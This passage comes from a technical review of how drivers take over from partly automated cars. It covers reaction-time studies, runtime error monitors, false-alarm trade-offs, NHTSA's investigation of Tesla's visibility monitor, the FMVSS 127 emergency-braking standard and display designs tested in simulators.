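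*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, lists an experiment in which young drivers who had been reading took an average of 3.61 seconds to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, a common skewed shape, allowing only the mean time would be too short for about 41% of drivers. Seven seconds would be too short for 5%, and ten seconds for 0.8%. Zhang and colleagues found that means and standard deviations rise together (a correlation of 0.82), so conditions that raise the mean usually make the slowest responses slower too.

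Giving drivers more notice leaves them a larger margin, even though they also take longer to take over. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found mean takeover times of 1.14 seconds with three seconds' notice and 3.04 seconds with seven, so the average margin grew from about 1.9 to 4 seconds. Liang and colleagues warn that drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer, but they say this approach needs more research.

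Early takeover requests worked well in a test-track study, *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022). Seventeen Volvo employees played a game on a tablet while the car appeared to drive itself at up to 70 km/h. A takeover request came 9 to 11 seconds before the car reached a row of cones. All the drivers took over well before the cones, and none crashed. But they had already driven through the cones twice by hand, so they knew what to expect.

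Cars on the road may give far less notice. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports real-vehicle tests in which two cars that had reached the limits of their steering automation requested a takeover only about half a second before leaving the lane. A request that late gives the driver little more time to act than a failure with no warning.

### Silent steering failures

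When automation fails silently, the driver gets no alert. The most systematic experiment on how quickly drivers notice and correct such a failure is reported in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020). It tested 20 staff and students at the University of Leeds in a fixed-base simulator, with one excluded from the analysis. The car followed a bend of 80 m radius at 8 m/s (about 29 km/h) in a lane 3 m wide. Participants kept their hands loosely on the wheel and pulled a paddle behind it to take over.

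Each trial lasted 15 seconds. Between five and nine seconds in, the researchers added a constant error to the car's rate of turn, which made the car drift. They measured the severity of a failure by how long the car would take to reach the edge of the lane if the driver did nothing. The 28 failures ranged from 2.23 to 19.51 seconds. Participants met four of these repeatedly, while the other 24 made the trials harder to predict. In half of the 192 trials, participants also did a task that occupied their minds but not their eyes, in which they listened for target letters, pressed a button when they heard one and kept count.

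Reaction time alone doesn't indicate danger, because a two-second reaction is ample for a slow drift and nearly fatal for a fast one. Mole and colleagues therefore measured the margin that remained when the driver took over:

time to lane crossing at takeover = time to lane crossing at failure − reaction time.

They modelled this margin as a normal distribution whose mean and spread both depend on severity and mental load. If F is the time to lane crossing at failure, and L is 1 with the listening task and 0 without it, the estimated mean in seconds is

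mean margin = 0.33 + 0.36F − 0.10L − 0.01FL.

For the most severe failure, where F is 2.23, this gives an average reaction time of 1.1 seconds and a margin of 1.1 seconds. For a gradual failure, where F is 9.55, drivers take 5.8 seconds to react and have a margin of 3.8 seconds. Drivers react 0.64 seconds later for each additional second available, so a designer who makes a failure develop more slowly gains only 0.36 seconds of safety margin per second added.

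For a typical driver, the standard deviation from one failure to the next was about 8% of F. The listening task reduced the average margin by about 0.1 seconds and probably increased its variability by about 10%. The task also made drivers' first steering corrections about 12% smaller than they would have been at the same margin without it.

The model is hierarchical. It estimates separate values for each participant and how those values vary between people, which let the researchers simulate drivers they had not tested. Differences between trials by the same person accounted for 61% of the predicted variation, and differences between people for 35%. Selecting quick drivers would therefore remove only some of the slowest responses, because drivers who are usually quick still respond slowly on some trials.

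Participants always took over while still in the lane, and left the road afterwards only nine times. To predict unsafe outcomes, Mole and colleagues counted any takeover with less than half a second of margin as too late. When F was two seconds, the model predicted that drivers would be too late in 1.3% of failures without the listening task and 4.4% with it. For gradual failures, with F above four seconds, the figures were about 0.5% and 1.5%.

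A failure that leaves so little time is realistic. If a car stops turning in a bend and goes straight on, its centre reaches the edge of the lane after about √(bend radius × lane width) / speed. At 70 mph on a typical British motorway bend, with a radius of 2,000 m and a lane 3.65 m wide, this takes 2.7 seconds. The side of a car 1.8 m wide would cross the line sooner, after about 1.9 seconds.

The main weakness of the experiment is that participants expected failures, since there was one in every trial. They also had no traffic and little to look at except the road. Mole and colleagues therefore treat their predictions as a best case, though they note that the lack of motion and vehicle sounds may have slowed participants' responses.

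They also estimated the possible effect of surprise. Earlier research had found that people responded about a second more slowly to their first takeover request. The model predicted that, with an extra second's delay, cars would leave the lane in more than 75% of failures on typical motorway and rural bends. The average margin on the motorway bend is 1.3 seconds, so the delay would leave only 0.3 seconds, less than the half-second a driver needs to recover.

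Later experiments have the same weakness, as the drivers whom George and colleagues tested were also expecting errors. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, told 48 drivers that their car could not detect hazards, then presented an event about once a minute. Their experiment still helps to show which step takes longer. When a pedestrian or car actually moved into the driver's path, drivers looked at it about equally early whether they were driving by hand or supervising, but supervisors acted 0.6 to 1.0 seconds later. The delay therefore came after they had looked, in understanding, deciding or moving, where an eye tracker could not have detected it.

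### Do hands on the wheel help?

A driver whose hands are in her lap has to move them before she can steer. The simulator study *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023) treats this movement as a separate part of reaction time and reports steering reactions of 1.18 to 1.74 seconds. None of its 32 drivers stayed in lane when the automation reached its limit in a curve.

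Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025), in *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better During a Level-2 Silent Failure?*, found a much larger difference. Drivers with their hands on the wheel first steered an average of 3.7 seconds after a silent failure, and those with their hands off after 8.5 seconds. All the hands-on drivers acted before the car crossed the lane boundary. Reaching for the wheel takes far less than the difference of almost five seconds, so most of that difference must come from how long drivers took to notice or understand the failure. Hands-on drivers may have felt the wheel move, or holding it may have kept them more involved in the driving.

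*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) found no clear benefit from requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. On a test track, drivers supervised seemingly reliable automation for 30 minutes before the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary balloon car or a rubbish bag about three seconds away. Thirty drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel and 30 did not. Those with the requirement typically steered 1.31 seconds before reaching the object and those without it 1.58 seconds before, which is not a significant difference. Nine of the 30 drivers with the requirement crashed, compared with 12 of 46 without it, a group that includes 16 drivers from an earlier experiment. Nearly all the drivers were looking at the road in the final two seconds, and many of those who crashed had expected the car to act.

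The type of failure may explain the conflict. A driver holding the wheel can feel a steering error, but a stopped car ahead exerts no force on the wheel. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that hands-on driving might help with abrupt steering errors, and cite an earlier study in which reminding inattentive drivers to keep their hands on the wheel improved their responses to a silent lane drift. The evidence for stationary obstacles is mixed. In the Delft experiment on backup control, far more hands-off than hands-on supervisors failed to respond to a fallen tree. Until better evidence appears, a designer can reasonably count on a hands-on requirement to save time when the car drifts, but not when it fails to brake.

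### When to rule out reliance on a person

To decide whether a design can rely on a person, the assessor should calculate the time budget from the moment the error becomes visible, in the worst conditions in which the system may operate. The rule is then to rely on a person only if

time budget − time for the manoeuvre to build up ≥ response time of the slowest driver the design must cover.

That response time must come from drivers who were not expecting a failure. If the only data come from drivers who were expecting one, the assessor should add at least a second to the measured time.

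The more frequent or severe a failure is, the slower the drivers the design must allow for. If a fleet meets a potentially fatal error 1,000 times a year and 99% of drivers respond in time, ten errors a year still go uncorrected. The designer may therefore have to allow enough time for the slowest driver in a thousand, and an experiment with 20 people cannot show how long that driver takes to respond. When there is too little data to show that a design passes, the assessor should treat it as failing.

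The case of a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 120 km/h clearly fails this check. The driver has 2.4 seconds to respond, or 1.9 after allowing for the brakes to build up. Across the experimental conditions Zhang and colleagues reviewed in which drivers got no request to take over, mean response times averaged 2.40 seconds, so even a typical driver could be too late. She can still serve as a second detector behind a machine monitor, but the designer should count on her only for the share of cases in which a surprised driver would act in time.

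A slow lane drift with a five-second budget looks much safer, but the design needs another safeguard here too. Mole and colleagues' model gives an average margin of 2.1 seconds, or 1.1 seconds after a one-second delay for surprise. That is enough for a typical driver, but if the margins vary about as much as the model predicts, roughly one driver in six would be too late.

The public may still blame a driver who had little chance of acting in time. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) asked 250 people about a crash in which the car had required the driver to take over immediately. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but did not shift the blame to the vehicle or its manufacturer.

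At Level 3, the rule applies only to takeover requests, because the driver doesn't have to watch for silent failures. A request with ten seconds' notice can pass if the designer needs to cover 99% of drivers and they respond like the young readers in the earlier example. About one driver in 120 would still respond too late, so the car must also be able to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre on its own.

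## Making the system detect and announce its own errors

A car can ask its driver to take over only if it has detected that something is wrong. Engineers add runtime monitors, programs that run alongside the driving software and check for signs that it is failing. A working monitor warns the driver of failures that would otherwise be silent, which gives a Level 3 driver something to respond to and a Level 2 driver a second chance to catch them. But every kind of monitor misses some errors, and because dangerous errors are rare, most alarms will be false even when the monitor is very accurate.

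### How a car can find its own errors

The most direct check compares sensors that work on different principles. If the radar reports a stationary object 120 m ahead and the camera software reports an empty lane, at least one of them is wrong. Two sensors are enough to detect the conflict, but a majority vote requires a third, such as lidar. This check suits the white lorry against a bright sky, because the lack of contrast doesn't affect radar. It misses anything that defeats all the sensors at once. It also raises false alarms, since radar picks up echoes from bridges, signs and metal in the road. Engineers therefore filter out many stationary echoes, but a filter strict enough to remove the echoes from every bridge will sometimes remove those from a parked lorry.

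A plausibility check uses earlier sensor readings to predict where each object should be next, then measures how far the new reading is from the prediction. Suppose the software expects the vehicle ahead to be 40 m away but measures 43 m, and its readings have a standard deviation of about 0.5 m. The new reading is six standard deviations from the prediction, which is too far to be noise. Such checks catch frozen images, lane lines that jump sideways and vehicles that vanish, but they miss errors that are steady from the start. If the software never detected a lorry, it has no prediction to check. If it follows an old lane marking that leads to a barrier, the readings can look plausible until the car reaches the barrier.

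Another approach is to estimate how uncertain the perception model is. Neural networks attach a confidence score to each object, but the score can be high even when the network is wrong, so engineers may train several networks separately and compare their outputs. If five networks put the chance of a blocked lane at 90%, 20%, 70%, 10% and 60%, the wide spread suggests that the image is ambiguous. If all five put it at 2%, the monitor gives no warning, even if they are all wrong because of the same gap in their training images. Engineers can also check whether objects scored at 90% are real nine times in ten, but a good result in clear weather may not hold in fog.

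Novelty detectors flag scenes unlike the training data. They reduce each image to a list of numbers taken from inside the network and measure how far that list is from those of the training images. An overturned lorry may be far from all of them even when the network confidently labels it as a building. The half-scrubbed lane markings at dusk probably would not be, because the road looks like thousands of others. Most unfamiliar scenes, such as a carnival float on a side street, are harmless, so novelty is only weak evidence of an error.

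A visibility monitor measures conditions instead of looking for a particular error. It can estimate how far ahead the cameras can still detect vehicles or lane markings, and the car can compare that range with its stopping distance. A car that takes one second to react and brakes at 5 m/s² on a wet road needs 145 m to stop from 120 km/h. If fog cuts the visible range to 100 m, the car should slow to about 97 km/h or less. The monitor works well for fog and a dirty lens, but less well for partial blinding by low sun.

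All five checks concentrate on perception. A car that correctly detects a motorcycle but still pulls out in front of it will pass every one, so planning needs its own monitor. This could be a simple, separately written rule that blocks any path that comes too close to a detected object.

### The investigation of Tesla's visibility monitor

There are few public figures on how well such monitors perform in production cars. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from a US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and upgraded it on 18 March 2026 to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis (EA26002) covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

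FSD relies only on cameras. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to recognise when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the agency's analysis, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, which involved conditions such as glare and airborne dust, the system did not detect the problem or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A plausibility check might notice when a detected vehicle vanishes from the software's tracking, but it can't catch the error if the software never detected the vehicle.

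Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, and it would probably not have changed the other six. These figures can't be used to estimate the monitor's hit rate, because the list excludes crashes that a timely warning prevented. Tesla also described limitations in its data and labelling that lead NHTSA to suspect it under-reported such crashes.

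In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed requests in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Among other things, the agency asked for the monitor's thresholds, its counts of hits, misses and false alarms, the conditions it cannot recognise, and what Tesla gave up when it reduced false braking. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise fog or glare once it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD switches off. A team designing any visibility monitor should have these figures before launch.

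NHTSA also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It requested everything related to a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone.

Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026, and the investigation still appears to be open. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a Tesla struck a parked patrol car that October, describes it as continuing, and no recall or closure seems to have followed.

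### Why most alarms are false

Tesla's engineers had to choose how much evidence should trigger an alert, as anyone who builds a monitor must. Suppose that one minute of driving in 100,000 contains a real error, and that a monitor catches 95% of these errors and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the other minutes. In 100,000 minutes, it would raise on average 0.95 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so about one alarm in 106 would be real.

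A driver who uses the system for an hour a day would get a false alarm about every 17 days and a real one about every five years. For half of the alarms to be real, false alarms would have to become roughly a hundred times rarer, matching the real ones at about one per 1,750 hours.

The table compares some ways of achieving this. The stricter monitor's figures are invented, and those for two monitors are calculated by assuming that each performs like the original and that their misses are unrelated.

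| Design | Errors caught | One false alarm every | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 95% | 17 hours | 0.9% |
| One monitor, stricter threshold | 80% | 167 hours | 7% |
| Alarm if either of two monitors triggers | 99.75% | 8 hours | 0.5% |
| Alarm only if both trigger, false alarms unrelated | 90% | 16,700 hours | 90% |
| Alarm only if both trigger, a tenth of false alarms shared | 90% | 167 hours | 8% |

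Requiring two monitors to agree greatly reduces false alarms if each monitor's false alarms are unrelated to the other's. If a bridge shadow or a patch of spray fools both of them even one time in ten, most of the benefit disappears. Designers who combine monitors should therefore measure how often they raise false alarms together.

Designers often accept frequent false alarms on purpose. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this as the fail-safe approach, in which designers set thresholds very low to avoid missing anything critical. There is a sound argument for it. If missing an error costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the car should sound the alarm whenever the chance of a real error exceeds about one in 1,000. But this treats the cost of a false alarm as fixed, when each one may also make the driver less likely to respond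 to the next. What matters for safety is

errors corrected = share the monitor catches × share of those alarms the driver acts on in time.

If drivers act on half the alarms from the monitor that catches 95% of errors, they correct 47.5% of errors. If they act on 90% of the alarms from the stricter monitor, which catches 80% of errors, they correct 72%. These response rates are invented, and a designer would have to measure the real ones.

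### What drivers learn from alarms and from silence

Researchers distinguish compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines as taking the lack of an alarm to mean that nothing is wrong. False alarms mainly reduce compliance. People who experience many of them respond to alarms more slowly and less often, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

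Driving studies disagree about how unreliable warnings affect drivers' responses. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports two experiments on detecting hazards in moving road scenes. In the first, the warning sometimes failed to sound but never sounded without a hazard. In the second, the researchers added false alarms, and participants ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low. Some earlier simulator studies found that drivers complied less as warnings became less reliable, while others found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. A designer therefore can't assume that a modest cut in false alarms will get drivers to heed warnings again.

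Misses affect how much a driver relies on the monitor. A driver who notices a miss should trust the monitor's silence less, but most misses end harmlessly and go unnoticed. The driver experiences an unnoticed miss as more time without an alert, which adds to her evidence that silence means safety.

In a 2007 laboratory experiment, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley compared automation prone to misses with automation prone to false alarms. Misses appeared to affect only how much people relied on the system's silence, while false alarms reduced both that reliance and compliance with alarms, and harmed overall performance more. But participants in such experiments encounter misses often enough to notice them, while drivers on the road may go years without noticing one. The test-track drivers who hit an obstacle after half an hour of seemingly reliable automation are a closer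 match to drivers on the road.

In one simulator study cited in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, drivers who had learned to ignore a system that gave false alarms suffered less when it missed a critical event than drivers whose alarms had been perfect. This does not justify adding false alarms, but a test of a monitor should include errors it misses, so that the assessor can compare how many of them drivers catch with and without the monitor installed.

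### Choosing when and how to warn

A graded alarm uses more than one threshold, and a likelihood alarm indicates how likely it is that an error is real. Suppose the designer splits the original monitor's alarms into two levels. A red alarm catches 70% of errors with one false alarm per 100,000 minutes, so 41% of red alarms are real. An amber alarm catches another 25% of errors but accounts for the other 99 false alarms, so about one amber alarm in 400 is real. Drivers can reasonably take the red alarm seriously, but they will soon learn to ignore the amber one.

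It may be better for the car to respond to the weaker evidence by itself. It can ease off the accelerator and leave a larger gap while it collects more readings, then alert the driver if the evidence gets stronger. The response has to be mild because unnecessary braking is also dangerous. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected* describes 18 complaints of false automatic braking on Freightliner lorries, some of which stopped completely in a travel lane. Truckers have also reported that the shadows of overpasses triggered the brakes.

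Timing involves a similar compromise. An early alert gives the driver more time, but *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* points out that the threat is then more likely to disappear before it matters, so the alert seems false to the driver. A monitor that requires a signal to last half a second before alerting the driver will reject many brief glitches, but at 120 km/h the car travels 17 m in that time.

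Where the limit is on a map, such as the end of a motorway, the car can give early, certain notice. For fog ahead, it might first announce that a takeover is likely and request one only when visibility falls below the limit. If visibility then hovers around the limit, the request could turn on and off repeatedly. Engineers can prevent this with two thresholds, for example by making the request when visibility falls below 100 m and withdrawing it only when visibility rises above 130 m. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* lists small fluctuations like these among the common causes of nuisance alarms, which annoy people because they don't fit the context.

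Sound reaches a driver wherever she is looking and interrupts whatever she is reading. A light can then direct her eyes to the explanation. Seat vibration still works when music is loud, but it conveys little about what is wrong. A silent yellow icon, like the one that replaced Tesla's red alert and chime, works only if the driver happens to look at the screen. A takeover request should make the necessary action obvious. If a steering fault and a stopped lorry trigger the same chime, the driver must work out which it is. For the same reason, takeover requests should differ from alerts about the driver's inattention.

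### When nobody responds

A takeover request needs a deadline after which the car acts alone. Suppose a Level 3 car at 120 km/h makes a request ten seconds, or 334 m, before a blocked lane. A gentle stop at 3 m/s² takes 186 m, so the car can wait 4.4 seconds before it must start braking. If drivers respond like the young readers in the earlier example, about a quarter will not yet have taken over by then, but the car's slowing will give them more time. If the car instead waits 7.9 seconds, when only full braking can stop it in time, just 3% of drivers will not yet have taken over, but waiting that long leaves no margin for a wet road and raises the risk of a collision from behind.

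The automatic response also has to work without whatever has failed. A car with blinded cameras can't use them to find the hard shoulder. It could follow a path it stored while the cameras still worked, or brake in its lane using radar.

### What the US emergency-braking standard requires

Automatic emergency braking is the last of these defences, and it can act even when the main driving software has detected nothing. The US standard, FMVSS 127, applies to cars and other vehicles of up to 4,536 kg. The official online text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires compliance from September 2029. Systems must work at 10 to 145 km/h for vehicles ahead and at up to 73 km/h for pedestrians.

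The track tests cover a narrower range. A car must avoid touching a stopped vehicle at up to 80 km/h without help from the driver. At 70 to 100 km/h, a test device presses the brake about one second after the warning, which is quick for someone who has been supervising automation. A car that passes these tests may still crash at motorway speeds. If a system can barely stop in time from 80 km/h, and it brakes at the same point and with the same force from 120 km/h, the car will hit the obstacle at about 89 km/h.

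The warning must combine a pulsing sound, 15 to 30 decibels louder than the cabin noise, with a steady red symbol near the driver's line of sight. However, the lead-vehicle tests don't require a warning when adaptive cruise control is on, as it usually is in a Level 2 car. A car could therefore pass them even if it brakes without first alerting its supervising driver.

There are two tests for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate, and in the other, it drives between two parked cars. These tests rule out some obvious faults, but they can't distinguish a system that brakes falsely every 17 hours from one that does so every 1,750 hours.

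The standard also requires the system to monitor itself continuously for malfunctions, including performance loss caused solely by a blocked sensor, and to light a warning lamp when it detects one. Carmakers asked for a procedure to test this lamp, but NHTSA refused (Federal Register, 2024). The agency has since changed its position. *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, which NHTSA issued on 24 November 2026, includes a plan for procedures to verify that systems detect malfunctions and alert the driver.

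Despite the announcement's title, NHTSA has only proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. The agency says that 2025 models had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests, and it has asked for data on false braking. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a safety group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users. A court challenge to the standard is on hold, and the 2029 deadline remains in force unless NHTSA adopts the change, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

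The emergency braking tests exclude rain, fog, smoke and driving towards a low sun. A system that complies fully can therefore still fail in glare or airborne dust, the conditions at issue in EA26002. A designer who relies on emergency braking as the independent detector for a stopped lorry has to test it separately in those conditions or prevent the automation from operating in them.

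## Showing the operator enough to see an error

When every monitor misses an error, the driver can still catch it, but only if she can compare what is actually there with what the car has detected and plans to do. She can see the road through the windscreen, but without a display she can infer these only from how the car moves, so a good display lets her notice a mismatch sooner.

### What the driver has to compare

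Endsley's three levels of situation awareness help a designer decide what to show, because at each level the driver needs to match a fact about the road with a fact about the car. *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning* sorts displays similarly, by whether they show what the car has detected, how it expects other road users to move, or what it plans to do. The table adds a row for who is in control.

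| What the driver needs to know | What the car can show | Error this can reveal | Error it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: what is there | A mark on each object the car has detected | A stopped lorry with no mark | A marked lorry that the car places in the wrong lane |
| Understanding: what it means | The lane line and the vehicle the car is following | The car is following an old lane marking | A hazard unrelated to either |
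| Anticipation: what happens next | The planned path and speed | A path that runs into the lorry | A steering fault that stops the car following its plan |
| Who is in control | Steering and speed control, shown separately | Steering has switched off unnoticed | Steering is on but wrong |

When a display marks the objects the car has detected, an error shows up as a missing mark. This is a weakness because people usually find an extra feature in a scene faster than a missing one, and the marks may draw the driver's eyes to objects the car has already detected. Showing the car's planned path makes the same error visible, for example as a line running through a pedestrian.

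If the car shows the traffic it detects on a central screen, the driver has to look down, remember the picture and look up again to compare it with the road. An augmented-reality head-up display marks the detected objects directly over the real ones, so she can compare the two without looking away. A remote operator needs to see these marks over the camera picture, because a scene redrawn from the software's detections would leave out whatever the software missed.

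A planned path has to extend far enough ahead to be useful. The driver can see the path touch a stopped lorry as many seconds before impact as the path is long. Without the display, her first clue is that the car has not begun its normal braking. The time she gains is therefore

time gained = length of path in seconds − speed / (2 × normal deceleration).

If the path covers five seconds and the car normally brakes at 3 m/s², she gains 2.7 seconds at 50 km/h and 1.3 seconds at 80 km/h. At 120 km/h she gains nothing, because the car should have started braking 5.6 seconds away from the lorry. To give her two seconds at that speed, the path would have to cover about 250 m, and she would have to be able to recognise the lorry from that distance.

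Some evidence suggests that drivers can use such a path. In one simulator experiment, drivers supervised hands-off automation for about 20 minutes before it missed an object in the road. Of the 21 drivers whose display always showed where the car would be one, two and three seconds later, 19 avoided the object, compared with 13 of the 23 whose display showed an arrow only for planned changes of path. In an online experiment, 394 Australian drivers looked at photographs with the car's path drawn in and judged correctly whether to intervene 87% of the time. Boxes around detected road users made no significant difference. But nobody in that experiment was driving. Every photograph also included a path, so we can't tell how accurate the drivers would have been without one.

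### Showing who is in control

A driver who thinks the car is steering when it is only controlling speed will expect it to correct a drift. Aviation researchers call this mode confusion. Pilots have made similar mistakes about what their autopilot was doing.

The Leeds simulator that Lee and colleagues used showed the automation's mode with a steering-wheel icon, which was grey when automation was unavailable, yellow when it was available and green when it was on. The automation switched on by itself if the driver did not press a button within ten seconds of it becoming available, and switched off if the driver turned the wheel by two degrees. These settings suited an experiment that needed the automation on most of the time, but in a production car they could switch it on or off without the driver intending it. A designer should therefore mark each change with a sound or vibration, particularly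 when the car stops steering. The icons should also differ in shape, since some colour-blind drivers can't easily tell yellow from green.

A green icon shows only that the automation is on. In the Leeds experiment, the icon was green even though the car could not detect any hazards. A car that offers both Level 2 and Level 3 also has to make it obvious which one is active, because the driver may look away only in Level 3.

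### Four displays tested during silent failures

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, April 2026) tested several of these ideas together in a simulator with 48 drivers aged 23 to 42 who were familiar with driver assistance. Each driver supervised a Level 2 car on an urban route and met six silent failures. The hazard was visible from the start in three of them, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light, and hidden at first in the other three, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked car. The hazard, or a clue to it, was in view for 8 to 15 seconds.

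The first group had no extra display. The second saw coloured boxes and labels on the objects the car had detected, and the third saw a green line showing the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, with a shaded stopping zone. The fourth saw both. During a failure, the hazard had no box, the planned path ran into it, or both. Half the drivers drove by day and half by night, so each combination of display and lighting had only six drivers.

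Drivers failed to take over in 32 trials, or about 14.5%. This rate is uncertain because the paper's summary gives a total of 218 trials, although 48 drivers with six automation failures each should give 288. The rate may also be too low, because Wang and colleagues counted a takeover as successful if the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake by more than 10% before the collision. The simulator then skipped the rest of the event, so the results don't show whether the driver would have avoided the hazard. On average, drivers took over only 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. At 50 km/h, a driver who starts braking 1.1 seconds from an obstacle and loses half a second while the brakes build up will still hit it at about 27 km/h.

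After each event, drivers rated their situation awareness, their trust and how safe they felt. Those who saw boxes rated their awareness 0.61 points higher, on a scale up to 7, than those with no display. Their ratings were also 0.45 points higher than those of drivers who saw boxes and path together, possibly because the combined display was too cluttered. Showing the path raised trust instead. Trust ratings averaged 45.7 overall and were 15.5 points higher with the path than with no display, and 20.8 points higher with both path and boxes than with no display.

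The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. Lighting and visibility mattered much more. The odds of a takeover were about 15 times lower at night than by day, and about nine times higher for visible hazards than for hidden ones.

Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly, by improving awareness. They estimated how much each display raised awareness and how strongly awareness predicted a takeover, then multiplied the two. For the boxes, this gives 0.84 × 0.51 = 0.43 on the model's scale, which is statistically significant. The path's indirect effect is also significant, at 0.33, but its estimated direct effect is −0.34, so the total is about zero. The direct estimate is very imprecise, so the path may have helped or harmed. The experiment had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized display effect, so it doesn't show that displays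 make no difference either.

The paper also contradicts itself about awareness at night. Its results section reports that awareness was lower, but its discussion describes a "night-time vigilance effect" in which it was higher. The statistics support the results section, and drivers took over less often at night. A designer should therefore not count on darkness to make people more alert.

### Why higher trust is a warning sign

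Drivers rated their trust just after the car had failed to respond to a hazard. Drivers whose display showed the car's path had often watched that path run into the hazard, yet they trusted the automation more than drivers without a display. If they had used the path as evidence of an error, their trust should have fallen.

A more favourable explanation is that drivers may feel more comfortable with a car whose mistakes they can see coming, and report this as trust in the automation. If so, they should also catch more of those mistakes, but the study found no clear sign that they did. Higher trust is dangerous if it leads drivers to check less. To find out whether a display helps drivers tell good performance from bad, an assessor should compare their trust after correct manoeuvres with their trust after failures. The difference should be larger with a useful display than without it.

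Petersen, Robert and Yang (2019), in *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, also found that giving drivers more information about the situation increased their trust. The information helped them do better at another task while the car drove, which was the purpose of the design. That aim is reasonable at Level 3, but a Level 2 driver who concentrates better on another task is probably supervising less.

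### Six expected failures and one rare one

Wang and colleagues gave each driver a practice drive that included a silent failure, then presented six more in a single experimental drive, so the drivers knew that the car would fail, what a failure looked like on their display and how to respond. George and colleagues changed the endangered motorcyclist's position between trials, which stopped drivers from learning where to look, but those drivers still expected errors.

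Drivers on real roads also have to learn which mismatches between the display and the road to ignore. Most unmarked objects will be harmless, so missing marks have the same false-alarm problem as warnings. A display that worked well in six consecutive failures may therefore not help when a single failure comes after two years.

### Drivers who see the hazard but wait

The Leeds study, published in May 2026, suggests that marking hazards better would not be enough. Lee and colleagues had 48 drivers complete four nine-minute urban drives at 30 mph, by hand and with hands-off Level 2 automation, in daylight and after dark. Each drive had six events. In three, a pedestrian from the left, a pedestrian from the right or an oncoming car moved into the driver's path. In the other three, the same road users approached but stopped in time.

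Supervisors looked at the real hazards about as early as manual drivers but acted later. The table shows the average time of the first braking or steering action, measured from the start of the hazard. Negative numbers mean the driver acted before the hazard began.

| Hazard | Driving by hand | Supervising Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | −0.58 s | 0.39 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s | 0.66 s |
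| Oncoming car turning across | −1.64 s | −0.59 s |

When driving by hand, people typically slowed or steered before the pedestrian on the left stepped out, but when supervising they waited until afterwards. They also responded less to pedestrians who stopped at the kerb when supervising, although easing off for someone who might step out is an easy precaution. Lee and colleagues' model implies that, in daylight, a typical driver had about a 50% chance of reacting to such a pedestrian when driving by hand and about 12% when supervising.

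These drivers were delayed even though they knew the car could not brake, so displaying its intentions might not fix the problem. Lee and colleagues suggest that the drivers expected the car to respond anyway, or needed extra time because their hands were off the wheel. If the second explanation is right, no display will eliminate all of the delay. The car itself could slow a little whenever it detects somebody near the kerb, though this won't help with the pedestrians it misses.

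Darkness had a smaller effect here than in Wang and colleagues' study. In the dark, drivers took longer to look at the pedestrian coming from the left (2.30 seconds instead of 1.85), but they acted no later. Both simulated roads had street lights, so a lack of street lighting can't explain the difference between the studies.

### Showing how uncertain the car is

A display can also show the uncertainty in the car's perception. In *Automation Transparency*, a study by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 34 people searched for targets on a tablet while a simulated Level 3 car drove them along a motorway for 20 minutes through changing fog. For one group, the instrument panel also showed an animated heartbeat, which rose from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog. Near the end, the car issued a takeover request seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle.

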